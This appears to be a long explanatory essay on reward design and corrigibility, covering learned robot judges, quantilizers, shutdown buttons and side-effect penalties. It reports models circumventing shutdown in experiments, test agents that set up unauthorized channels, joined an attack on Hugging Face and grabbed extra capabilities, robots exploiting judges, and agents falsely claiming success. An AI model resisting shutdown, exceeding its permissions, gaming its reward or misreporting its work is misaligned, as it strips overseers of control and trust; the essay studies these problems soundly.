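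This objection is correct, but it applies just as much to setting weights by interviewing a client about gambles. Comparisons at least let the designer check the assumption by predicting choices the algorithm hasn't seen.

### Models that judge whether the robot succeeded

The judge no longer has to be a person. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can watch a video of a run and score it against an instruction. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, survey 114 methods of scoring robots with such models. Some estimate whether the task is done, others how far the robot has got, and others which of two runs is better. (Not every system has made the switch: the robot policy π*0.6 learned from human labels of success and failure.)

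One method needs no extra training. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, give a model the video so far, along with a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, and measure the probability that the model would answer "True":

score at time t = log P("True" | video up to t, instruction)

On 497 successful runs, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.942 with time, compared with 0.316 when the same model wrote its progress estimates as numbers. Chen and colleagues then used the scores to weight the demonstrations from which a real robot arm learned. The arm did better on all six tasks than it did with unweighted demonstrations, improving from 7 out of 10 to 10 out of 10 at putting a doll in a box.

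However, any score that rises steadily will correlate with time on a successful run. Liang and colleagues tested 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots, including many in which the robot failed or lost progress. A control that used only elapsed time got a perfect 1.000 on their version of the correlation. TOPReward gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt at a task less often than chance would predict. The best judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in at least three-quarters of cases, where random choice would succeed in fewer than half.

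Judges were much worse at detecting setbacks, meaning moments when the robot lost progress. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of images, it detected 36% of setbacks, and only 33% of those it reported were real. When it was given the whole sequence, it detected only 24% of setbacks, but 74% of those it reported were real. Judges also tended to miss objects put in the wrong place, because this looks like progress. None could report that the camera hadn't shown the important part. A courier scored this way might get credit for leaving the parcel on the wrong desk, or keep its credit after the parcel fell off the right desk.

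Such errors matter more when a robot trains on the scores, because it may learn to cause them. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a run that ended with the robot still holding a toy monkey above the towel it should have put it on. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave that run 5 out of 5, but gave only 2 out of 5 to a run in which the robot opened a drawer as asked. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), one judge's score kept rising during training on a nut-assembly task that the robot never completed. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 failed mainly in this way, while the paper's own specialized judge more often gave scores too flat or noisy to learn from.

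A designer can make a judge stricter. *VLAW* (2026) counts a run as a success only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which removed many of the false successes. But a stricter threshold won't help if the judge gives "yes" a high probability for a run that failed.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied a failure of this kind that standard checks miss. They used a judge called Robometer to train a robot in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, then ran the learned behavior on a real arm.

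| Training signal | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened another drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Learned judge | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Learned judge, other objects put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The learned judge scored a random success from the simulation above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. A designer who looked only at the success rate or the judge's overall accuracy would think the judge was working.

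Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training that penalizes a robot for moving too far from its initial behavior. The ideal outcome of such training is

new chance of a run ∝ old chance × exp(score / c)

where c sets the strength of the penalty. In simulation, successes initially had an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer runs 0.61 and all runs together 0.32. Both kinds of run scored far above average, so both became more common, at the expense of runs in which the robot achieved little. As a rough check, take c = 0.5 and give every run the average score of its group. Successes should then rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. Actual training raised them to 27% and 25%.

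This suggests testing the judge before training by having it score a few hundred runs of the untrained robot, and rejecting it if a known kind of failure scores higher than the runs it would replace. The test gave the right answer in all nine of their studies. They also found a repair, shown in the last row of the table. After each simulated run, the program puts every object the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, and the judge scores the new images, so the robot gets no credit for opening the wrong drawer. The test and the repair both work well for failures that somebody has thought of, but the test requires a category for the failure, and the repair requires a simulator.

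### Reward functions written by language models

A learned judge is a neural network that is hard to inspect. A language model can instead write the reward function as ordinary code, which a designer can read and correct. Eureka, a 2023 system, established this approach. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes how a language model writes 16 candidate functions, a simulated robot trains on each, and the model receives statistics on every term before writing the next batch. According to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), Eureka's functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

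These functions usually combine several terms. *RDA* (2026) reproduces Eureka with a prompt that specifies a weighted sum of terms, each scaled from 0 to 1, plus a large one-time reward for success. The language model, instead of a designer, chooses the factors and weights, then revises them using the results of trial runs. *RDA* itself adds a review of what the robot visibly did, since a table of averages may not show why a run failed.

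Success in simulation doesn't guarantee success on a real robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that a four-legged robot trained with one Eureka function had a forward speed of 0.0 meters per second in the real world. The robot had trained without variation in friction and other physical properties, and the language model had received no safety instructions. A successor, DrEureka, added both, and its robots could walk in the real world without further training.

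Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, show that the reward is sometimes the wrong thing to fix. Their system, LIMEN, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write both the reward and the code that determines what information the robot receives.

| Task | Reward only | Reward and information |
|---|---|---|
| Place one object beside another | 19% | 99% |
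| Ordered steps across several rooms | 1% | 85% |
| Follow a moving point with a robot arm | 70% | 45% |

In the first two tasks, the default information didn't make the relations between objects clear, and no reward could make up for that. In the arm task, the default information was already sufficient, and the extra information probably interfered. The search can also be unreliable. Of five attempts at the multi-room task, two found functions with success rates of 69% or more, and three never reached 10%.

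All of this depends on having a way to tell which candidate function is best. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka's feedback relies on an existing measure of performance, and Jaswal and colleagues likewise supply a test of success for each task. A four-legged robot passes their test if it survives repeated pushes and stays within 10 centimeters of its starting position on average. The designer therefore still has to write a goal indicator, and the composite function only helps with training. If the client also cares about energy or wear, the test has to include them, because the search keeps whichever function passes most often.

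Newer systems automate this step too. In the Eureka-style search described in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra builds the simulated task and its evaluator before writing any reward functions. This saves the designer more work, but an error in the evaluator can affect the choice of every later function. A person therefore still needs to check the evaluator against what the client wants.

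## Does a limited goal limit how hard the agent tries?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, argue that a modest goal indicator can lead to unlimited effort in any agent that maximizes expected utility. If the evaluator checks for one parcel on one desk, for example, such a robot could still find more to do after delivering the parcel.

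### The broom and the cauldron

Yudkowsky made the argument in a 2016 talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, and Soares repeated it in a 2017 one, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. Both use the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. The broom's utility function is a goal indicator:

U = 1 if the cauldron is full, and U = 0 if it is empty

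The score can't go above 1, and the broom earns nothing for filling a second cauldron. But the broom can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full. The cauldron might have a slow leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. The broom's expected utility is the probability it assigns to the cauldron being full, and Soares, in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, points out that 99.99% gives a higher score than 99.9%. So the broom fetches another bucket if that would raise the probability even slightly. It may also build more brooms, in case something happens to the original. Yudkowsky stresses that this doesn't require any instinct to survive or reproduce, since extra brooms make a full cauldron a little more likely.

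The gain from each extra precaution shrinks quickly. If each one halves the chance of failure, ten of them reduce it from one in a thousand to about one in a million, and no number of precautions can add more than 0.001 to the broom's expected utility. The bound on the score limits these gains but not how much water and time the broom will use to get them, because its utility function doesn't include water or time.

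The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it checks them repeatedly, because it might have miscounted or one clip might not meet the specification. Each check has some value because the agent could still correct a mistake. In a later version, the target is a million paperclips, and the agent can't rule out that its memory of making them is false. Bostrom adds that the agent continues only as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

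Yudkowsky and Soares also criticize the broom's utility function for omitting things people care about, such as keeping the workshop dry and not killing anyone. These omissions can cause harm even without excess effort, since a broom that stops after one bucket could still knock someone down the stairs on the way to the well. Excess effort makes the omissions more dangerous because it leads the agent to try unusual options. Yudkowsky observes that if the broom could only fill the cauldron or leave it empty, the missing terms might not matter much.

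Endless pouring is bad only because water, time and dry floors have value. If the utility function includes their value, a maximizer has a reason to stop pouring.

### Costs as a brake

Suppose the courier robot can check its route before setting out. Each check uses one unit of energy, takes 4 minutes and halves the corridor's chance of failure. The original composite utility subtracts 2 points for the energy and 2 for the time, and a delivery is worth 100 points, so a check is worth making only if it raises the chance of delivery by more than 0.04.

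| Checks before leaving | Chance of delivery (also the goal indicator's score) | Composite total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9000 | 81 |
| 1 | 0.9500 | 82 |
| 2 | 0.9750 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 0.9875 | 77.75 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 51 |

With the composite utility function, the robot makes one check and leaves. Once its chance of delivery is above 96%, another check like this would lower its expected score, even if it guaranteed success. The broom was still fetching buckets at 99.9%. At that probability, removing all the remaining uncertainty would gain the robot a tenth of a point, which is what it loses by spending 12 seconds.

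Under the goal indicator, no number of checks is best, because planning one more always scores higher. But a robot that never finishes checking never delivers the parcel. A deadline fixes this problem without making the robot economical. If it could leave at 10:00 and has to deliver by noon, it makes 27 checks, which take 108 minutes, and then takes the corridor. A deadline limits only time, whereas Soares defines a "task" as a goal with limits on space, time, the degree to which the agent can fulfill it, and the effort it requires.

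The cauldron argument is correct about the goal indicator, but it doesn't count against maximizing expected utility in general, because a maximizer stops adding precautions as soon as the next one would lower expected utility.

However, penalties limit the robot's effort only if the designer has included them and set them correctly. Suppose the robot can phone the recipient instead of checking the route, and a call also halves the chance of failure. The call takes six seconds and practically no energy, so the robot loses only 0.05 points. It would call the same person seven times about one parcel, because the function has no penalty for interrupting people. A penalty of 5 points per interruption would prevent even the first call.

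Copies are another gap. If the robot can send a second courier with a duplicate parcel, and the function counts only the first robot's energy, the second trip is free. The prices also have to be right relative to the goal. If an overanxious designer values a delivery at 10,000 points and changes nothing else, a 4-point check is worth making for a gain of 0.0004. This is the part of the cauldron argument that survives against composites. Soares warns that maximizing makes small errors in the objective "blow up", and a capable agent will tend to find whichever resource its designer forgot to price. (Penalties on an agent's overall impact are an attempt to cover everything the designer didn't list.)

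### Agents that don't look for the best plan

A designer who doubts the weights in the utility function can change the decision rule instead. A satisficer, an idea that goes back to Herbert Simon in the 1950s, takes the first action whose value exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is a 0.85 chance of delivery and the courier considers its plans in the usual order, it rejects staying parked and accepts the corridor. It stops there, without considering the careful plan or a 27th check.

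Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent still has reason to maximize a utility function that rises more slowly as reward accumulates. They suggest a function that falls after the agent has received enough reward. This would stop Bostrom's agent from making a 33rd paperclip, but the agent would still gain by recounting its paperclips, because the function penalizes having too many as well as too few.

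Satisficing doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent will find first. If the stairs come before the corridor in the courier's list, the courier takes the stairs. A more capable agent might first think of building a maximizer to do the job, because a maximizer will meet almost any threshold. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) calls this an obvious objection and presents Jessica Taylor's quantilizer as a possible way around it.

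A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would take, with their usual frequencies. It ranks these by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected harm from anything the utility function omits is therefore at most 1/q times (ten times, if q = 0.1) what it would be if the agent imitated people.

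Suppose human porters in the courier's building take the corridor 70% of the time, go carefully 19.9% and use the stairs 10%. One time in a thousand, a porter sets off the fire alarm to empty the building, which gives a 99.9% chance of delivery. The false alarm does 5,000 points of harm, but the robot has only a goal indicator, so its score doesn't include that harm.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of delivery | Expected harm from alarms |
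|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the porters | 0.001 | 0.917 | 5 |
| Quantilize, q = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.960 | 50 |
| Quantilize, q = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.964 | 500 |
| Maximize | 1 | 0.999 | 5,000 |

The top tenth of the porters' behavior consists of the alarm, which makes up 1% of it, and the careful plan. So the quantilizer nearly always follows the careful plan. It would also hardly ever build a maximizer, because porters don't build them.

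The table shows the main objection. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of delivery but multiplies the harm by ten. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that, in general, a quantilizer is more dangerous than the behavior it imitates to the extent that it is more powerful. The guarantee also limits harm only relative to the base distribution. If the porters' own habits are harmful, a limit of ten times that harm offers little protection, and if an action's hidden harm has no upper limit, the guarantee does not hold.

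Repetition weakens it further, because small chances of harm add up over many runs, as they do under a limit on damage per run. When harm depends on a combination of choices, the bounds multiply, so two separate choices at q = 0.1 can make a harmful pair of actions a hundred times as likely as it was among the porters.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects both satisficers and quantilizers because their safety benefit doesn't justify limiting an agent's planning everywhere, including where strong planning would be harmless. This objection is compatible with Taylor's bound, and a client with a modest task and a well-understood base distribution might accept weaker planning.

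*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) proposes an agent that aims for a range of acceptable expected totals, which the designer specifies for several measures at once. The agent looks for a policy whose expected totals fall within that range. A courier that aims for a chance of delivery between 0.88 and 0.92 could take the corridor. It could also reach 0.90 by going carefully on 94% of days and staying parked on the rest. The agent therefore needs additional safety and performance criteria to choose among the policies that qualify.

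### A button that stops the agent

If an agent may try too hard, its operators will want to be able to stop it. But a courier with a goal indicator scores 0 if someone suspends it halfway down the corridor, so if it can foresee this, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. The obvious repair is a utility function that switches with the button:

- if nobody presses the button, 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 otherwise
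- if someone presses it, 1 for suspending operations and 0 otherwise

Soares doubts that anyone could define suspension without loopholes. The robot might switch itself off after asking another robot to finish the delivery. But even if the definition had no loopholes, the function would give the robot a reason to influence whether someone presses the button. Its best plan, the careful one, delivers with probability 0.96, while suspending is easy and certain to earn 1. The robot therefore gains 0.04 if someone presses the button, so it has a reason to press the button itself or alarm its operators into doing so. If the designer lowers the reward for suspending to 0.5, the robot loses 0.46 when someone presses the button, so it has a reason to keep people from pressing it.

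Only an exact tie removes the stake, and a compensating term, θ, is meant to produce one. The robot gets its normal utility if nobody presses the button, and its suspend utility plus θ if somebody does, where

θ = best expected normal utility − best expected suspend utility

Here θ is 0.96 − 1 = −0.04. The robot now expects 0.96 either way and has no reason to influence the button. This approach is called utility indifference.

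Its defect appears when the robot can change its own software. Suppose deleting the code that reads the button would free some memory and raise the chance of delivery from 0.96 to 0.961. After the deletion, the robot can no longer suspend itself, so its best suspend utility is 0, and θ changes to match.

| | Keep the button's code | Delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses the button | 0.96 | 0.961 |
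| Somebody presses it: suspend utility | 1 | 0 |
| θ | −0.04 | 0.961 |
| Somebody presses it: total | 0.96 | 0.961 |

The robot deletes the code. Losing the ability to suspend doesn't lower its utility, because θ exactly offsets the loss. The suspend utility appears once with a plus sign and once, inside θ, with a minus sign, which leaves only the normal utility. The robot therefore plans as if nobody will ever press the button. It won't sabotage a working button for its own sake, and if the code is still there when somebody presses the button, it will suspend. But it will approve any update that removes the code as unused, or build helpers that ignore the button, if doing so improves delivery even slightly. Soares wanted operators who can switch the function, a system with no interest in which function is active, and a system that protects the operators' ability to switch, but utility indifference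 does not achieve the last of these.

Yudkowsky describes another attempt, which is to find a policy that is best given the probability of a button press under that same policy. Often no such policy exists.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that some learning algorithms can be interrupted repeatedly without learning to avoid it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this guarantee covers particular algorithms and holds only in the limit of long training, so it doesn't extend to deployed agents in general.

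### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, explains why the difficulty keeps coming back. Suppose an agent has a shutdown button, and its preferences meet some mild conditions, including transitivity and indifference to button-tampering as such. If it prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects after one, it will reliably try to prevent the press, and if it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to cause the press. Thornley also proves that the more an agent cares about the distant future, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate the button.

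One way out is to train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, as Thornley (2025) proposes in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. A courier trained this way prefers a ten-minute run with a delivery to a ten-minute run without one, but has no preference between a run that operators cut short after five minutes and one that lasts an hour. Its preferences violate completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Thornley proves that an agent with such preferences, if it also meets some further conditions, maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each run length is.

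Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried this on agents that collect coins on small grids, where stepping on a button postpones the end of the game. The reward pays less for coins from games of a length the agent has often chosen before. They scored the agents on two measures:

Neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

Usefulness = Σ P(length) × (coins expected at that length ÷ most coins possible at that length)

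With two possible lengths, neutrality reaches its maximum of 1 when the agent chooses each half the time. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this usefulness score leaves out a loss. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game two. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects two, while a perfectly neutral agent averages 1.5. If the long game offers 100 coins, the averages are 100 and 50.5, yet the neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. A courier would lose the most where staying switched on matters most, for example if it could choose whether to plug itself in before a long delivery.

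*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises a different objection: an agent that ignores how likely each run length is will treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty, and may plan for that case. The paper's method modifies any given goal so that the agent shuts down on command without trying to prevent or cause the command. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead ranks a shutdown instruction strictly above the task, as in the ranked utilities that Nayebi approximates with large weights.

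Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorem describes the cases people most worry about, because it leaves out that someone has asked the agent to stop, and the request is evidence that continuing may be dangerous. Suppose the courier's composite includes a penalty of 10,000 points for a disaster, and the robot puts the chance of one at 0.001. The expected penalty subtracts 10 points from the corridor's 81, so the robot goes. If a shouted "stop" raises the chance to 0.05, the expected penalty rises to 500 points, and the robot does better to shut down.

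This works only if the disaster is in the robot's utility function, or if the robot is trying to serve a person's utility and knows it is unsure what that utility is. A courier with a goal indicator learns nothing relevant from the shout unless the disaster would also stop the parcel from arriving. Thorstad's reply therefore defends composites and inferred functions well, but not goal-only functions like the broom's.

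### Whether trained systems are maximizers

The agents discussed so far have been ideal maximizers with explicit utility functions. Present-day systems are produced by training, and nobody writes code that tells a language model to maximize the probability of a full cauldron. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that neither rationality nor practical pressure requires agents to act as if they maximized expected utility. Designers could therefore build something more like a tool, with preferences that are consistent within a narrow job and don't extend beyond it.

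Yudkowsky replies that an agent without a consistent utility function will waste resources, like the person whose circular preferences cost them a little money at every swap. Training that removes such waste should leave an agent that behaves as if it had a utility function. But even Bostrom points out that an agent loses little from inconsistencies that nobody is around to exploit. Consistency also doesn't determine what the function contains, so a model trained on examples of people who check their work once and then stop could be perfectly consistent and still have no tendency to check 27 times.

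Researchers also disagree about whether training makes agents accept being stopped. Paul Christiano argues that rewarding deference in training could make deference self-correcting, since a mostly deferential system would help its developers fix its remaining faults. *The Veto Variable* conjectures instead that trained agents will usually treat their goals as settled, but says that no result decides between the two views.

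Experiments on shutdown give mixed evidence. Thorstad reviews a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of math problems and announced partway through that requesting another problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, all from 2025, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. When instructed to allow it, two of them still got around it in 2% of runs or fewer, but the third, Grok 4, did so in 72%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared in the three models they tested once the instructions explained how to comply. The models may simply have put their assigned task first, which fits a limited version of the cauldron argument, that an agent told only to finish will treat an interruption as an obstacle. The results are much weaker evidence that models would resist a clear order to stop.

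A more serious incident occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve legitimately. More than a thousand agents set up an unauthorized message board, and hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the incident with colleagues from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research, reported that the agents often acquired capabilities, such as better internet access, just because they might be useful later. Some agents gave up their own computing environments to pass information to others, which fits Yudkowsky's point that an agent can take extreme measures to complete a task without any instinct for survival.

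The incident is strong evidence that a narrow task doesn't keep a trained agent's effort narrow. But these agents were facing failure, whereas the broom keeps working when it has almost certainly succeeded. Language models may more often make the opposite mistake, stopping too early because they wrongly believe they have finished. The agents Advani studied often announced success after failing, so another check would have been worth the effort.

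## What happens to the factors a designer leaves out

An agent can do harm without excessive effort if it has a use for something its utility function doesn't count. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

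### Competition for a shared resource

Omitted factors usually suffer because they compete with the counted ones for the same resource. Suppose the courier robot has parcels to deliver all day and shares an elevator with the office staff. The elevator can make 100 trips a day. The client values both kinds of trip, with diminishing returns, at

10√(robot trips) + 10√(staff trips)

but the robot's utility function counts only its own trips.

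| Robot trips | Staff trips | Robot's score | Value to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 126.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 141.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 126.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Up to 50 trips, the extra deliveries benefit the client more than they inconvenience the staff. The robot has no reason to stop at 50. Its last ten trips add about 5 points of value for the client but subtract 32 because they leave the staff with no elevator.

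A client who notices this might add half a point to the function for each staff trip. The robot would still take all 100 trips, because it gains half a point each time it replaces a staff trip with its own. The function has to include the diminishing returns as well as the missing factor.

Russell's "often" is a real qualification, because nothing happens to an omitted factor that doesn't compete with a counted one. The forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* adds that an agent aiming for an ordinary value, such as exactly 20 deliveries a day, would seem to have little reason to disturb anything. But if its score falls with the square of the miss, then

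expected score = −(average − 20)² − variance

The robot can bring the first term to zero by doing its job, but to reduce the variance it has to control whatever makes its days unpredictable, including the people who use the elevator.

### A theorem about omitted factors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, made this argument precise. In their model, a person cares about a number of factors but can include only some of them in the robot's utility function. They assume that:

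- the person always prefers more of any factor
- every factor draws on a shared limit, so once the robot reaches the limit, it can raise one factor only by lowering another
- each factor has a lowest possible value
- the robot's score rises with every factor it includes, and the robot keeps improving its score until it gets as close as possible to the maximum

The first result is that if the robot settles into a final state, every omitted factor is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted factor were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a factor it is scored on, and do better.

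The second result gives the condition under which this is a disaster. For any level of utility, however low, the person's utility will end up below it if an omitted factor can fall far enough, whichever factors the designer included. This guarantee holds if and only if, for every such level, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns ensure this, given some further conditions on the functions.

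Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and nothing can fall below 0. The total starts at 16. A system that counts only revenue and engagement will raise each to about 7.07 and reduce the other two to 0, which lowers the total to about 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with all four at 5.

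In this version the floor at 0 keeps the loss small. An unlimited loss requires a factor that can fall a very long way, which is more plausible for human safety than for elevator trips. The theorem also describes the end point of optimization, and a robot choosing among four plans for one parcel stops far short of it. But the theorem guarantees eventual harm whether the designer omits one factor out of fifty or forty-nine.

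One of the three remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze is for the robot to leave every omitted factor exactly as it found it. Any gain in a suitably chosen score would then also be a gain for the person. This is difficult because nobody has listed the factors the robot should leave alone.

The person could instead replace the function at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot might sacrifice a huge amount of an omitted factor for a tiny gain before the first update. It works better if the robot lowers omitted factors only to raise counted ones. The person can then include the factors that currently add the most value for the resources they use. When the robot makes 10 elevator trips and the staff make 90, one more robot trip adds about 1.6 points of value and one fewer staff trip subtracts about 0.5, so the person can safely count only robot trips for a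 while. At 50 trips each, the gain and loss are equal, and the person should stop the robot. The robot must change things slowly enough for the person to react, and it must not obstruct the updates.

With the two remedies combined, the robot trades the least valuable factor for the most valuable one at each update and holds everything else fixed. Repeating this leads to the best possible state.

### Adding the missing terms

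The obvious response to a missing factor is to add it. In MIRI's 2017 talk, Soares listed some of what the enchanted broom's owner cares about besides a full cauldron, which is worth 1 point:

- −10 if the workshop floods
- +0.2 if it's funny
- −1,000,000 if someone gets killed
- "a whole lot more"

Suppose the broom has three ordinary plans, and its owner would also mind an empty village well (−2) but hasn't thought of it.

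| Plan | Full cauldron only | Soares's listed terms | Listed terms and the well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the cauldron once | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Pour until the workshop floods | 0.999 | −9.001 | −9.001 |
| Pump the well dry | 0.995 | 0.995 | −1.005 |

With the original function, the broom floods the workshop. With the terms Soares lists, it empties the well instead. That is much less bad for the owner, but still worse than filling the cauldron once. Adding a term for the well fixes this case, but a broom with more plans to choose from might find another plan whose harms aren't on the list.

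The courier's composite utility omits fewer factors than the goal indicator, so it rules out more bad plans, but its extra terms can give the robot new reasons to sacrifice the factors it still omits. Suppose a shortcut through a meeting room has the same 0.90 chance of delivery as the corridor but takes 6 minutes and 1 unit of energy. The composite scores the shortcut at 85 and the corridor at 81, so the robot interrupts the meeting every time. The goal indicator scores both routes at 0.90, so the robot would have a reason to prefer the shortcut only if it made delivery more likely.

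A composite score can also look complete when it isn't. Anyone who reads "1 if the parcel arrives" can see that the rule leaves out nearly everything, and may decide to monitor the robot. Four sensible terms with carefully chosen weights are more likely to reassure people.

An added term can also make things worse if it rewards a means to the goal, like taking pieces in chess. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for a means can do this. In its example, the agent gets a large reward, M, for reaching the real goal, but then has to spend a very long time in a state that gives little reward. If the designer also gives it M/20 for each step it stays at an intermediate goal, the agent gets the most reward by staying there forever. Similarly, if the courier got 1 point for each minute it carried the parcel, it would gain half a point, after the time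 penalty, for every minute it delayed the delivery.

Still, adding terms to the utility function works well for harms that somebody can name. *RLVP* (2026) trained language-model agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks that had rules, such as reading a record before changing it. Agents rewarded only for the outcome learned the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every run. Penalizing violations nearly eliminated them, while success stayed high. On a harder benchmark, which the small model rarely solved with or without the penalty, the penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth.

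### Penalties for side effects in general

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe a robot that has to move a box across a room and will knock over a vase if that is faster. The designer can penalize breaking the vase, but a real building contains too many kinds of "vase" to list. Amodei and colleagues suggest penalizing change in general, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and a random change will more likely hurt than help. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the usual form:

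reward = specified reward − λ × (deviation from a baseline)

The designer has to choose the baseline, the measure of deviation, and the weight λ.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested different baselines and measures of deviation on small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person. When the baseline was the state of the world when the robot started, eating the sushi counted as an irreversible change, and robots with the more sensitive measures of deviation took the dish off the belt. In another, the robot earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt. When the baseline was what would have happened had the robot never acted, it included a broken vase, so most versions of the robot collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. A stepwise baseline,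 which is what would happen if the robot did nothing at the present step, avoided both problems.

For the measure of deviation, Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which averages the loss of access to every possible state:

deviation = (1/N) × Σ max(reachability from the baseline − reachability from here, 0)

Here N is the number of states, and reachability runs from 0 to 1. A simpler measure depends only on whether the robot can still return to the baseline, so it gives the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. In a test where the robot had to move a box out of its way, the simpler measure let it push the box irreversibly into a corner. With relative reachability, the robot took a slightly longer route and pushed the box somewhere less restrictive.

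The relative reachability penalty isn't proportional to the damage, though. If states differ only in which vases are intact and travel time doesn't matter, breaking the first vase makes half of all states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. The second vase adds 0.25 and the tenth only about 0.001, so a robot that has broken nine vases has little reason to spare the next one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving important states more weight, which would help, but someone would have to decide which states are important.

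Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed a related method called attainable utility preservation. It measures how much an action changes the robot's ability to achieve other goals:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Qᵢ is the best expected total reward the robot could get for auxiliary goal i after that step. The method also rescales the sum before applying λ. If the auxiliary goals were watering the plants and collecting the mail, the courier would incur a penalty for breaking a wheel, which makes both goals harder, and for taking a master key that makes them easier. Turner and colleagues penalize gains because a robot that disables its off switch keeps abilities it would otherwise lose.

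The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects. On five grid-world tests, including one with an off switch and one with a person in the robot's path, the full method got the best result every time, while an ordinary learning agent failed three. A version that learned without a model of its environment failed the off-switch test.

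In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells, and its side-effect score measures how much it disturbs unrelated green patterns. A neural network derived the agent's single auxiliary goal from random exploration. The table compares this agent with one trained without a penalty.

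| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

A cruder penalty on every changed cell prevented more side effects in two of the three static tasks, but the agent with that penalty usually earned nothing when new cells appeared at random. The results are encouraging because nobody told the agent that green cells mattered, but they vary a lot between tasks. When Turner and colleagues raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

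### Known failures of side-effect penalties

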